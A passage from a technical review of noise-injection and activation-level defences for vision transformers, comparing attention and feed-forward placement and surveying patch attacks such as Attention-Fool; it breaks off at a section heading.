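Unlike value noise, score noise can't push the output outside the range of the values, because the output is still a weighted average of them. If all tokens have the same value vector, score noise has no effect on the output. Both kinds of noise disturb the attacker's gradient inside the head, which flows through the values and the scores. With the weights held fixed, the derivative of $o_i$ with respect to $v_j$ is $a_{ij}$, which only score noise changes. The derivative with respect to the score $s_{ij}$ is $a_{ij}(v_j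 - o_i)$, which both kinds change. An attacker can average over either kind with EOT.

The variance formula becomes unreliable when attention is concentrated or $t$ is large. For the head with half its weight on one token, at $t = 1$, the noise factors of the 196 weaker tokens average 1.65, while the favoured token's single factor has a median of 1. The favoured token's weight therefore typically falls from 0.50 to about 0.38. Here score noise adds variance and also shifts weight from one strong token to many weak ones.

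Large $t$ has the opposite effect on a head with uniform attention, concentrating weight on one arbitrary token. At $t = 1$, the largest of 197 noise factors is typically about 15, which gives its token less than 5% of the weight. At $t = 3$, the largest factor is typically above 3,000, and its token receives roughly a third of the weight. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) divides score noise into a shared part and a token-specific part, and likewise warns that one unusually large token-specific term can dominate a softmax average.

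### Noise on queries, keys and whole tokens

A defender can also add noise one step earlier, to the query. If $\zeta$ is the noise on $q_i$, each score $s_{ij}$ changes by $\zeta \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. The same $\zeta$ appears in all 197 scores. Its effect along the average key is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax. The rest changes the output, for small noise, by

$$\Delta o_i \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\,(k_j \cdot \zeta).$$

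Because all the terms contain the same random vector, they may not cancel even when there are many tokens. Suppose half of the tokens show an object and half show background, with keys $+k$ and $-k$ and values $D$ above and $D$ below the mean. Query noise that changes each score by a small random amount with standard deviation $t$ raises the scores of one half and lowers those of the other, so the output moves by $tD$. Independent score noise of the same size would move it by only $0.07\,tD$.

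Noise on the keys is drawn separately for each key, so for a single query it acts like independent score noise with $t^2 = \tau^2 \|q_i\|^2/d$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the key noise. But all 197 queries use the same noisy keys, so the errors in different output tokens are correlated.

Most noise in a real network enters the token before the head computes queries, keys and values, so it changes all three. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the rule for linear layers then no longer applies, because the attention scores are quadratic in the input. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) compares two ways to calculate the resulting variance, with attention weights either held fixed or treated as noisy. It adopts fixed weights, partly because this is faster and partly because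 the variances can grow quickly with depth when the weights are treated as noisy. Both papers estimate the uncertainty of predictions and don't deal with attacks, but the problem is the same. The formula $\sigma^2\sum_j a_{ij}^2$ is exact for noise on the values alone, but for noise on whole tokens it is an approximation, and probably a poor one when the noise is large enough to change which tokens a head attends to.

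### What the skip connection carries past the average

Noise added to a head's values, queries or keys reaches the rest of the network only through the attention output. Noise already in a token when it arrives at the attention layer also travels along the skip connection, which does not average it.

An idealised layer shows how much this matters. Assume uniform attention over $N$ tokens, identity matrices in place of $W_V$ and $W_O$, and no layer normalisation. Token $i$ becomes $z_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j z_j$, so its noise is

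$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)\xi_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\ne i}\xi_j ,$$

with variance

$$\sigma^2\Big[\Big(1+\frac{1}{N}\Big)^2 + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\Big] = \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{3}{N}\Big).$$

Even perfectly uniform attention removes none of a token's existing noise, because it adds a much less noisy average to the noisy original. For 197 tokens, this raises the standard deviation of the noise by 0.8%.

This can still improve the ratio of signal to noise. If all tokens carry the same signal, the sum contains it twice with hardly any more noise, so the ratio nearly doubles. Abdullaev, Tkachenko and Nguyen (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers with Insights from Image Filtering and Boosting*, describe the skip connection in this way, by analogy with "boosting" in image denoising, which adds a filtered image back to its input. They assume that attention keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the signal's length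 and a fraction $\gamma$ of the noise's length, and that the cosine between the old and new signal is at least $\beta$. The ratio then grows by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+2\alpha\beta+\alpha^2}}{1+\gamma},$$

provided that $\gamma$ is smaller than both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.07$ the factor is at least 1.87. The condition on $\gamma$ means that attention has to suppress noise more than signal. That is plausible for independent random noise and broad attention, but information that differs from patch to patch also shrinks in the average.

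If the defender adds noise only to the patch embeddings, the classification token starts without noise and receives only averaged noise at the first attention layer. This token, which determines the model's answer, can therefore be much less noisy than the patch tokens it attends to.

When the idealised layer is repeated, each layer doubles whatever all tokens have in common and leaves the differences between them unchanged. After $L$ layers the noise variance of a token is $\sigma^2\,[1 + (4^L-1)/N]$. With 197 tokens and four layers, the common noise has a variance of about $1.3\sigma^2$, which exceeds that of the token's own noise. Real blocks also contain normalisation, learned matrices and feed-forward layers, so these figures don't apply to ViT-B/16. But attention still adds a mixture of the same noise terms to every token, so noise that was independent at first becomes partly shared.

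### Shared noise and the attacker's perturbation

Attention can't average out noise that all tokens share. Let a fraction $\rho$ of the noise variance come from a term that is identical in every token. The weights sum to one, so this term passes through unchanged, and the output variance is

$$\sigma^2\Big[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_j a_{ij}^2\Big].$$

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for uniform attention to follow correlated activations through untrained transformers. Even a small shared part noticeably increases the remaining noise. With uniform attention over 197 tokens, the remaining noise is 0.07σ at $\rho$ = 0, 0.12σ at 1%, and 0.32σ at 10%.

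A defender can use this and add the same random vector to every value, which no attention pattern will reduce. Noise on the weights, the default in Parametric Noise Injection, has a similar effect. If the defender adds a random matrix $R$ to $W_V$, the head's output changes by

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, u_j R = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij} u_j\Big) R .$$

The same $R$ multiplies every token, so averaging over tokens does not cancel its entries. The change shrinks only to the extent that the tokens cancel in the average. Heads that spread attention over many tokens should therefore reduce weight noise less than activation noise. This is a prediction from the formula; Rakin and colleagues and Dziedzic and Krishnan compared the two kinds of noise in convolutional networks.

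The attacker can benefit from the same property. Let the attack shift each value by a vector $\Delta_j$, so that, with fixed weights, the output shifts by $\sum_j a_{ij}\Delta_j$. Under an L∞ budget, changing one patch doesn't reduce how much the attacker may change another. The attacker can repeat one pattern in all 196 patches, and the patch embedding, being linear, turns it into the same shift of every patch token. (Layer normalisation then makes these shifts somewhat unequal.) If every value shifts by the same $\Delta$ of length $\delta$, the output also shifts by $\delta$, while the injected noise shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$. The ratio of attack to noise is then

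$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}},$$

which for uniform attention is 14 times the ratio in a single token. In this case attention weakens the defence and leaves the attack at full strength.

If an L2 budget instead limits the combined length of all the value shifts to $\varepsilon$, the attacker has to divide it among the tokens. The output moves furthest when each shift is proportional to the weight $a_{ij}$. It then moves by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$, while the noise has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\sum_j a_{ij}^2}$. The ratio is $\varepsilon/\sigma$ for every attention pattern, so averaging helps neither the attacker nor the defender. Activation noise might therefore lose more of its value in attention under L∞ attacks than under L2 attacks. However, the calculation only shows what an attacker could do, and the actual difference depends on how much of a real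 adversarial perturbation the tokens share.

In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained vision transformers with softmax attention and four alternatives. Gaussian noise on the images produced little difference between the five types of attention, so they switched to fog, which changes neighbouring patches together. The differences were larger under fog. When both training and test images of CIFAR-10 were foggy, softmax attention kept 92.0% of its clean accuracy, and a variant that also makes the weights each token receives sum to one kept 95.5%. These results loosely fit the distinction between independent and shared noise, but they didn't test whether correlation between patches was the reason.

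### When attention is concentrated

A head that attends to few tokens averages little, so more of the injected noise survives. This seems to help the defender, although such a head may also be easier to attack through its weights. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, study attacks on attention maps used to explain a model's decision. They prove that the largest possible change in the weights shrinks as the lowest entropy the layer can reach rises. Entropy, like the effective number, is highest for uniform weights, so an attacker can redirect attention only slightly in a layer that cannot concentrate it.

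Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, observed a related pattern in a vision transformer that locates abnormal regions in brain scans. They sorted the images into five groups by how many tokens each output token attended to in the last layer. PGD reduced the model's performance less in groups with broader attention, both with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained model also attended more broadly overall. These are correlations between groups of images, which may differ in other ways.

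Nafez and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, but it is weaker than the observation. They derive an upper limit on the perturbation an attacker needs and show that this limit is higher when attention is broad. A higher upper limit doesn't mean that the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

If the correlation reflects a causal effect, broad attention both protects the weights against the attacker and removes the defender's value noise. To separate these effects, a defender would need to compare robust accuracy with the noise on and off, across heads or images with different effective numbers.

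### Attention as a smoothing filter

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes attention as a filter that smooths differences between tokens. It splits the tokens into their mean, called the direct-current component, and everything else, called the high-frequency component. It proves that repeatedly applying a softmax attention matrix makes the high-frequency component vanish relative to the mean. The proof needs only positive weights that sum to one for each query, so it holds whatever the queries and keys are.

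The theorem describes what happens in the limit of many repetitions. For a single layer, Wang and colleagues give the bound

$$\|\mathrm{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2m}}{e^{2m}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\;\|\mathrm{HC}[X]\|_F ,$$

where HC is the high-frequency component, SA the output of one head, $n$ the number of tokens and $m$ the largest absolute score. This bound is loose. If all scores are zero, attention is uniform and erases every difference between tokens, yet the square root equals 1 and would allow the differences to survive in full. With 197 tokens and scores up to 1 in size, it equals 2.7. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that one trained layer smooths anything, unless the value matrix shrinks its inputs enough. Wang and colleagues also show that a skip connection can keep the high-frequency component from dying out, which agrees with the variance calculation above.

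Abdullaev and colleagues relate attention to image denoising more directly. Suppose several patches are noisy copies of similar clean patches, and estimate the clean patch $i$ by the vector $\hat{x}$ that minimises

$$\sum_j K_{ij}\,\|y_j - \hat{x}\|^2 ,$$

where $y_j$ are the noisy patches and $K_{ij}$ measures similarity. Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted average of the patches, with weights proportional to $K_{ij}$. Attention has this form if $K_{ij}$ is the exponential of the score. A classical denoiser called non-local means uses $K_{ij} = \exp(-\|y_i-y_j\|^2/h^2)$ instead. Expanding the square gives

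$$-\|y_i-y_j\|^2 = 2\,y_i\cdot y_j - \|y_i\|^2 - \|y_j\|^2 .$$

The term $\|y_i\|^2$ is the same in every score for query $i$, so it cancels. If all patches have the same length, the third term cancels too, and with $h^2 = 2\sqrt{d}$ the two methods give identical weights. Layer normalisation makes token lengths roughly equal, apart from its learned constants.

Abdullaev and colleagues prove the equivalence only for one layer with a single head and identity matrices for queries, keys and values. A trained head has learned matrices and may attend to tokens for reasons other than similarity. Their model also assumes random noise with mean zero, but an adversarial perturbation is neither random nor zero-mean. A denoiser that averages similar patches will treat a pattern repeated in all of them as part of the image.

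Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured smoothing in trained networks. On ImageNet, feed-forward layers increased the high-frequency content of the feature maps, and attention layers almost always reduced it, except in the first part of the network, where they increased it too. Attention layers also tended to reduce the variance across each feature map, while feed-forward layers raised it, and overall the variance grew with depth.

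These results support the idea that attention averages in practice. But Park and Kim measured how much features vary across an image, and much of that variation is information about the image. Injected noise could shrink by a different factor, because a head may attend to tokens with similar features but independent noise. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) calls a similar quantity a signal-to-noise ratio, but it counts variation between tokens as noise, so its figures don't describe injected noise either.

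Park and Kim also added random noise of different frequencies to the input images. The vision transformer was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and robust to high-frequency noise, while the convolutional network ResNet showed the opposite pattern. Low-frequency noise changes neighbouring patches in similar ways, so by the shared-noise formula, attention should average out less of it. The formula doesn't fully explain the results, because the highest-frequency noise alternates between pixels inside a single patch, and the patch embedding can remove it before any attention layer.

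### Noise measured in a trained vision transformer

The most direct evidence comes from an interpretability study, *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy added Gaussian noise at every layer normalisation of ViT-S, a smaller model with 384 numbers per token. The modified layer normalises the token, adds noise, normalises again and then applies the learned constants. Because the noise is added inside the layer normalisation, it reaches the skip connection only through the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers. Murphy fine-tuned the model for 25 epochs to reproduce the noise-free original's answers, with a fixed overall limit on how much information could pass through all the noisy layers.

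Murphy then ran the network repeatedly on the same image and separated the variance at each feed-forward layer into noise added there and noise inherited from earlier layers. The patch tokens had much more inherited noise than the classification token. In the classification token, inherited noise stayed below the noise added locally until the last layer normalisation, where training had made the local noise unusually small. We would expect this if the classification token averages over many patches. However, the measurement doesn't separate noise inherited through attention from noise inherited through the feed-forward layers, and Murphy doesn't report the effective numbers of tokens needed to test the variance formula.

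Another experiment tested whether the noise in different tokens was related. Murphy ran the noisy model many times on one image and, at a chosen layer, recombined the runs so that each token came from a different one. This made the noise independent across tokens without changing its distribution within each token. The output moved closer to the noise-free model's, and the improvement was larger at later layers. Murphy suggests that the transformer combines many partly redundant noisy measurements and does so better when their errors are independent. This agrees with the calculation that attention gradually turns independent noise into shared noise, which later layers can't average out.

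Fine-tuning also adjusted how the noise was distributed. In most blocks, it put more noise on the attention layer's input than on the feed-forward layer's. Averaging would explain why noise does less damage there, though the attention layer may also need less precise input. The result suggests that noise with the same $\sigma$ reduces clean accuracy less when a defender adds it before attention. It doesn't show whether the noise also hinders an attacker less there, because Murphy compared clean images with blurred, recoloured, noisy and faded ones, not with adversarial images.

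## What changes when the defence sits in the feed-forward layers?

A feed-forward layer does not combine tokens, so noise added inside it is not weakened by averaging, as noise on attention values is. The noise still passes through a weight matrix and then through the next attention layer, which does combine tokens.

### Noise on the hidden units

Take the 3,072 hidden values of one token after the GELU, and let the defender add independent noise $\xi_m$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of them. The layer's output changes by $\xi W_2$, and the noise in output entry $k$ has variance

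$$\sigma^2 \sum_{m=1}^{3072} (W_2)_{mk}^2 .$$

The sum is the squared length of column $k$ of $W_2$. The corresponding sum in the attention formula, $\sigma^2\sum_j a_{ij}^2$, can't exceed 1, but the columns of $W_2$ can have any length. If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/3,072, a scale at which a random layer neither enlarges nor shrinks its signals, every column has a length of about 1. The noise then leaves the layer with strength $\sigma$, compared with $0.07\sigma$ under uniform attention. With the common Xavier initialisation, which sets the variance to 2/(3,072 + 768), it would grow to $1.26\sigma$.

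Training changes the column lengths, so these figures don't describe a particular trained model. But a defender can compute all 768 lengths once from the weights, and they hold for every image. The attention layer also ends in an unconstrained matrix, $W_O$, which could enlarge the averaged noise again, although it would enlarge the head's signal too.

Noise at full strength also reduces accuracy on clean images more. If the inputs to the GELU follow a standard normal distribution, its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.59. By Dziedzic and Krishnan's rule, a network would need training with the noise once $\sigma$ comes near 0.59.

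The attacker has an advantage here too, because coordinated changes in the hidden units add up in $W_2$ while independent noise partly cancels. If the weights are normally distributed with variance 1/3,072, an attack that shifts every hidden unit by a small amount $c$, with signs that match column $k$, moves output $k$ by about $44c$, while the noise there stays at $\sigma$. A shift of one hundredth of $\sigma$ per unit would move the output by $0.44\sigma$. Real attacks will achieve less, since the attacker can't freely set the 3,072 hidden values, which are all determined by the token's 768 entries.

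### Noise before the GELU

The defender can also add the noise earlier, to the input $t$ of each hidden unit. GELU multiplies small noise by its slope at that point,

$$\mathrm{GELU}'(t) = \Phi(t) + t\,\varphi(t),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The slope is close to 1 for active units, whose input is well above zero, and close to 0 for inactive ones. Because GELU is curved, the noise also changes the unit's average output, which becomes

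$$t\,\Phi\Big(\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\Big) + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\;\varphi\Big(\frac{t}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\Big)$$

for Gaussian noise. Some calculated values:

| Input to the unit | Output without noise | Fraction of small noise that passes | Average output with noise of σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.01 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| −1 | −0.16 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
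| −3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

For standard normal inputs and the weight scale above, adding small noise of size $\sigma$ before the GELU produces output noise of about $0.68\sigma$. If only one unit in ten is active and the rest are far below zero, the output noise is about $0.32\sigma$. Which units are active depends on the image, so the output noise for a given $\sigma$ also varies by image, whereas it is fixed when the noise is added after the GELU.

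The change in the average output recurs in every run and in every token with a similar input, so it doesn't cancel like random noise when a later attention layer averages over tokens or an attacker averages over runs. In effect, the defender has replaced GELU with a slightly different activation function that the pretrained weights are not adapted to.

Noise added before the GELU changes the attacker's gradient by changing the GELU's slope. For a unit with input 0, noise of +0.5 raises the slope from 0.50 to 0.87, and noise of −0.5 lowers it to 0.13. Noise added after the GELU does not change the layer's own derivative, so it disturbs the gradient only through later layers. An attacker can average over both kinds of noise with expectation over transformation (EOT).

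### The next attention layer

After the feed-forward output is added to the skip connection, each token has noise that is independent of the noise in other tokens. The next attention layer averages this noise much as it averages noise on its own values. Only the copy carried by the skip connection around that layer keeps its full strength.

Noise in the classification token affects the model's answer most. The noise that feed-forward layers add to this token stays in it to the end of the network, while noise from the 196 patch tokens can reach it only through attention. In block twelve, feed-forward noise in the patch tokens has no effect, because no attention layer follows and the model's answer is computed from the classification token alone.

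A result on query attacks shows what the difference in strength is worth. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analyse an attacker who tries a random step and keeps it if the model's output gets closer to an error. Noise can reverse that comparison. Let the defender add noise of variance $\nu$ to the activations $h$ at some layer, let the attacker's trial steps have variance $\mu$, and let $L$ be the attacker's objective. To first order, the probability of a wrong decision rises with

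$$\frac{2\nu}{\mu}\;\frac{\|\nabla_h L\|^2}{\|\nabla_x L\|^2}$$

and levels off when this quantity is large. The choice of layer therefore matters through the squared gradient $\|\nabla_h L\|^2$.

If the objective responds equally strongly to the outputs of block twelve's attention and feed-forward layers, then with the weight scale above and uniform attention, the squared gradient is 197 times as large at the feed-forward layer's hidden units as at the attention values. The same $\sigma$ thus confuses the attacker far more in the feed-forward layer. But $\nu\|\nabla_h L\|^2$ is also the variance that the noise causes in the objective on clean images. Making the noise on the attention values 14 times as large would confuse the attacker as much as the feed-forward noise does, and lose about as much clean accuracy. In this approximation, placement changes the appropriate noise level but not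 the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

The feed-forward layer is then more practical to defend because one noise level works for all images, whereas in attention the right level depends on the head and the image. The trade-off could still differ between the two layer types if the gradients change differently in each during an attack. In VGG19, a convolutional network, Nguyen and colleagues found that the ratio of the two gradients rose when they moved an image one step towards misclassification. Noise would then disturb the attack more than it disturbs clean images. The first-order argument doesn't determine whether this rise is larger in feed-forward or attention layers.

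### Changing one hidden unit at a time

Many activation-level defences change each activation separately. In a feed-forward layer, changing hidden unit $m$ of token $i$ by $\delta$ changes the layer's output for that token by $\delta$ times row $m$ of $W_2$. This change does not depend on the other hidden units, and it does not affect the layer's output for other tokens. Capping a unit therefore directly limits how much it can change the token's output.

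In an attention layer, by contrast, each entry of a query is multiplied by the matching entry of all 197 keys, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Raising one score therefore lowers the weights of all the other tokens. A defender who caps an attention weight must either rescale the others or accept weights that no longer sum to one.

The difference is clearest for defences that rearrange a network without changing what it computes. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (Duan, Bai and Yang, 2026) proposes PARDEF, which protects a stored model against tampering with its weights. The defender uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the channels, so that an attacker can't easily find the sensitive ones. An error-correcting code repairs or detects altered bits when the model loads. During use, the model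 averages its outputs over five runs with slight noise on the weights, or takes a vote over 25 runs if the top two classes are close.

PARDEF began as a defence for convolutional networks, and Duan and colleagues extended it to DeiT, a widely used family of vision transformers. The extension is straightforward in the feed-forward layer, where the defender can put the hidden units in any order as long as the columns of $W_1$, the entries of $b_1$ and the rows of $W_2$ are reordered the same way. This works because GELU acts on each unit separately. PARDEF doesn't rescale across the GELU, because doubling the input doesn't double the output. For example, GELU(2) is 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is 1.68. Rescaling by positive factors would have worked with ReLU.

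Attention layers need more coordination than feed-forward layers because queries and keys must always change together. The attention score is the sum of products $q_m k_m$, so reordering only the queries would multiply the wrong entries together. Within each head, PARDEF applies the same order to queries, keys and values, and it does not rescale queries or keys. This is stricter than necessary, because the order of the values only has to match the rows of $W_O$, and a defender could double an entry in all queries if the same entry in all keys were halved.

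On ImageNet, PARDEF lowered DeiT-Tiny's clean accuracy from 72.2% to 70.8% and DeiT-Small's from 79.9% to 77.8%. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after the attacker changed its weights.

| Attack on the weights | DeiT-Tiny, undefended | DeiT-Tiny, PARDEF | DeiT-Small, undefended | DeiT-Small, PARDEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFlip: flips 100 selected bits | 96.7% | 43.5% | 92.5% | 39.8% |
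| P3A: alters 7 (Tiny) or 14 (Small) hidden dimensions | 91.4% | 54.2% | 88.7% | 50.8% |
| APA: small changes to many weights | 57.6% | 18.9% | 52.6% | 16.3% |

Duan and colleagues didn't repeat their strongest attacks on DeiT. On convolutional networks, these attacks, which countered all parts of the defence at once, raised P3A's success by 8 to 11 percentage points over attacks that countered a single part. Duan and colleagues also didn't protect attention and feed-forward layers separately.

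PARDEF addresses a different threat from adversarial images. A reordered network computes the same function as the original, so an image that fools the original also fools the reordered network. PARDEF shows that a method for convolutional networks needs less adaptation in feed-forward layers than in attention, but it gives no evidence that feed-forward layers are the better place to resist adversarial images.

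### Large activations that a defence may remove

Clipping and pruning are easy to apply to single activations, but a few very large activations may be important for robustness. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) study these "massive activations", typically fewer than ten values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In vision transformers, they found these values in the classification token. The values appear in an early layer and then pass through later layers along the skip connection.

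One experiment set the four largest activations of ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer, to zero and compared the result with zeroing four random ones. Because this also lowered clean accuracy, the experiment measured how many predictions stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

| ViT Tiny | Clean accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.88% | 39.84% |
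| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% |

Fahradyan and colleagues explain this with the distance between a token and the points where hidden units switch on or off. For a unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$, and a token $x$, the distance is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|}.$$

A very large entry in $x$ pushes most units far from zero, so small changes to the image don't switch them. Consistent with this, their count of switching boundaries near each image rose from 47.6 to 62.0 when they removed the four largest activations, but barely changed, to 47.2, when they removed random ones. Their proof covers a network with ReLU and skip connections but without attention or layer normalisation.

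In a vision transformer, layer normalisation may also contribute. Suppose one of a token's 768 entries is 100 times as large as the typical spread of the others. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which this entry raises to 3.7 times that spread. The division therefore shrinks all other entries, including the attacker's changes to them. Setting the large entry to zero would make those changes 3.7 times as large at the input of the next layer, while the constants $b_1$ stay the same. This example uses an invented token, and the learned constants of the normalisation could offset part of the effect.

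The experiment does not show how much of the loss is specific to robustness. Removing the four largest activations damaged the model in general, and a damaged model may change its answers more easily under any disturbance. Removing random activations is a weak control because they are so much smaller that setting them to zero hardly changes the token.

The massive activations also sit on the skip connection, not among the 3,072 hidden units, so the result doesn't show that clipping hidden units is harmful. However, Fahradyan and colleagues cite work that traces massive activations in language models to normalisation and feed-forward layers. If this also holds for vision transformers, a tight cap in an early feed-forward layer could prevent massive activations from forming. They also cite a finding that language models lose much of their performance when massive activations are set to zero,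 but hardly any when each is set to its average over many inputs. A defender who has to overwrite a large activation might therefore do better to use its average value than zero.

### Experiments that come close to a comparison

No published experiment seems to compare the same activation-level defence in the feed-forward layers only, in the attention layers only, and in both, under the same attack. No paper appears to give the averaging in softmax attention as a reason for defending only the feed-forward layers either.

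The closest comparison of where to place a defence concerns hardware errors. In *Global Clipper*, Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) flipped random bits in DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, two object-detection transformers. Earlier defences record the range of each activation layer on clean images, then cap values outside that range or set them to zero. Sved and colleagues argue that these limits aren't enough in a transformer, because a wrong value in an attention layer spreads across the image, and restricting the softmax in the same way would impair the attention block. They left the softmax alone and added range limits to the linear layers of self-attention.

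In DINO-DETR, limiting values at the activation layers and in attention reduced the share of images with faulty detections to nearly 0% for errors in activations and below about 3% for errors in weights. Limiting them at the activation layers alone did clearly worse. In Lite-DETR, the best version set out-of-range values to zero at the activation layers and capped them in attention, which reduced faulty detections from 4.5% to 0.5% for errors in activations.

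The experiment's design favours the added limits, since Sved and colleagues injected the transformers' errors into the linear layers of self-attention. They did not test limits in attention alone. A flipped bit can turn a normal value into an enormous one, which a range limit catches easily, but an attacker who changes an image slightly may keep every activation within its normal range. A range limit also has to allow the massive activations, and on the skip connection a single range wide enough for them would hardly restrict the other values.

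In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), Islam, Chacko and colleagues made 500 adversarial images for ViT-B and compared each layer's output for the attacked image with its output for the clean one. In the middle of the network, the feed-forward outputs diverged earlier and more than the attention outputs. In the last three blocks, the attention outputs diverged strongly too. This could be a reason to defend the feed-forward layers, but the comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the vectors. A layer's output can change direction a lot and still have little effect if it is small compared with what the skip connection carries.

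The defence NeuroShield-ViT identifies neurons that are important for attacked images but not for the clean originals, and multiplies their activations by a factor below 0.5. It measures a neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by its gradient. On 100 ImageNet classes, the defence raised ViT-B's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 11.7% to 71.3% and reduced its clean accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7%. Scaling neurons in the first block alone gave high accuracy, while scaling them only in the last blocks left it near zero. The structured noise of Preble and colleagues also worked better in a transformer's first three layers than in later ones.

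The reported gains of NeuroShield-ViT are probably too high. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defended ViT-B classified 60.0% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 62.2% under PGD with 20 steps and 72.3% with 100 steps. Accuracy should fall as the number of steps grows, so this rise is a warning sign of gradient masking. Islam and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason for the one-step results. The pattern would also arise if they computed the attacks on the undefended network, because a longer attack would fit that network's weaknesses more closely. They report no attack designed against the scaling, and they tested on only 200 images per dataset.

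Islam and colleagues could have used NeuroShield-ViT to make the missing comparison between attention and feed-forward blocks, since its algorithm takes a list of the layers and blocks in which to scale neurons. They varied the layers but left the choice of block to future work. Gu and colleagues also note that their random defence for vision transformers could go into a single layer instead of all of them.

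## Can attention itself be defended?

A defence of attention has to protect both the attention weights and the values, because an attacker can alter either. Patch attacks test such a defence most directly. The attacker replaces a small square of the image with arbitrary pixels. The attack budget limits the area of the square but not how much each pixel inside it can change, so the patch is usually visible.

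### How one patch captures the average

The attacker wants the token under the patch to dominate each head's weighted average. If the other 196 tokens have equal scores, that token's score must be 9.9 higher than theirs to get 99% of the weight.

Attention-Fool, an attack by Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, raises these scores directly. Let $p$ be the token under the patch. For one head, the attack computes the average score between its key and all $n$ queries,

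$$L_{\mathrm{head}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ip},$$

after rescaling the queries and keys to an average length of 1 so that heads are comparable. It combines heads and layers with a smooth maximum, the logarithm of $\sum e^{L_{\mathrm{head}}}$, which rewards a large effect in a few heads more than a small effect in many. The attacker then maximises this term together with the usual classification loss. A second version counts only the score for the classification token's query.

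One key can score highly with all queries only if the queries point in similar directions. Lovisotto and colleagues expect this in trained transformers, because the learned constants of layer normalisation shift the tokens away from zero, and queries and keys then form separate clusters. The attacker moves one key towards the query cluster, which is easier when the weights are large. The largest singular value of $W_Q W_K^\top$, which limits how much the scores can magnify a change, was 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained ViT-B and 61 after training.

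Ordinary PGD exploits this weakness poorly. On a natural image, the part of the gradient that flows through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part that flows through the values. The softmax causes this, because the derivative of a weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is nearly zero when $a$ is close to 0 or 1. PGD on the classification loss therefore mostly attacks the values. Attention-Fool avoids the problem by using the pre-softmax scores.

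In the main test, a patch of 16 × 16 pixels covered exactly one token in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The white-box attack on undefended models used 250 steps of PGD with momentum, which carries forward part of the previous steps' direction.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD on the classification loss | With Attention-Fool, classification-token version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | no attention |
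| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, images of 384 × 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, images of 384 × 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Momentum also affected the results. Without it, ViT-B's accuracy was 13.5% under PGD and 2.6% under Attention-Fool. Placing the patch in the corner also favours the convolutional network, since a patch in the centre might harm it more.

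Attacks on the object detector DETR give stronger evidence that capturing attention is enough to make a model fail. In one version, a 64 × 64 pixel patch optimized only to raise attention scores in the first encoder layer, with no loss term for the model's output, reduced mean average precision from 54.4 to 2.1.

*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2022) compared transformers and convolutional networks of similar size, trained the same way. One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. But DeiT-small did better when 96 of the 196 patches had ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur, failing on 7.4% of images against 18.2% for ResNet-50. Attention maps suggest that the transformer gives little weight to corrupted patches but a lot to adversarial ones.

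Two other architectures support this explanation. MLP-Mixer, which also processes patches but has no attention, was about as robust as ResNet. So was Swin, a transformer in which each token attends only to a local window.

### Flattening the softmax

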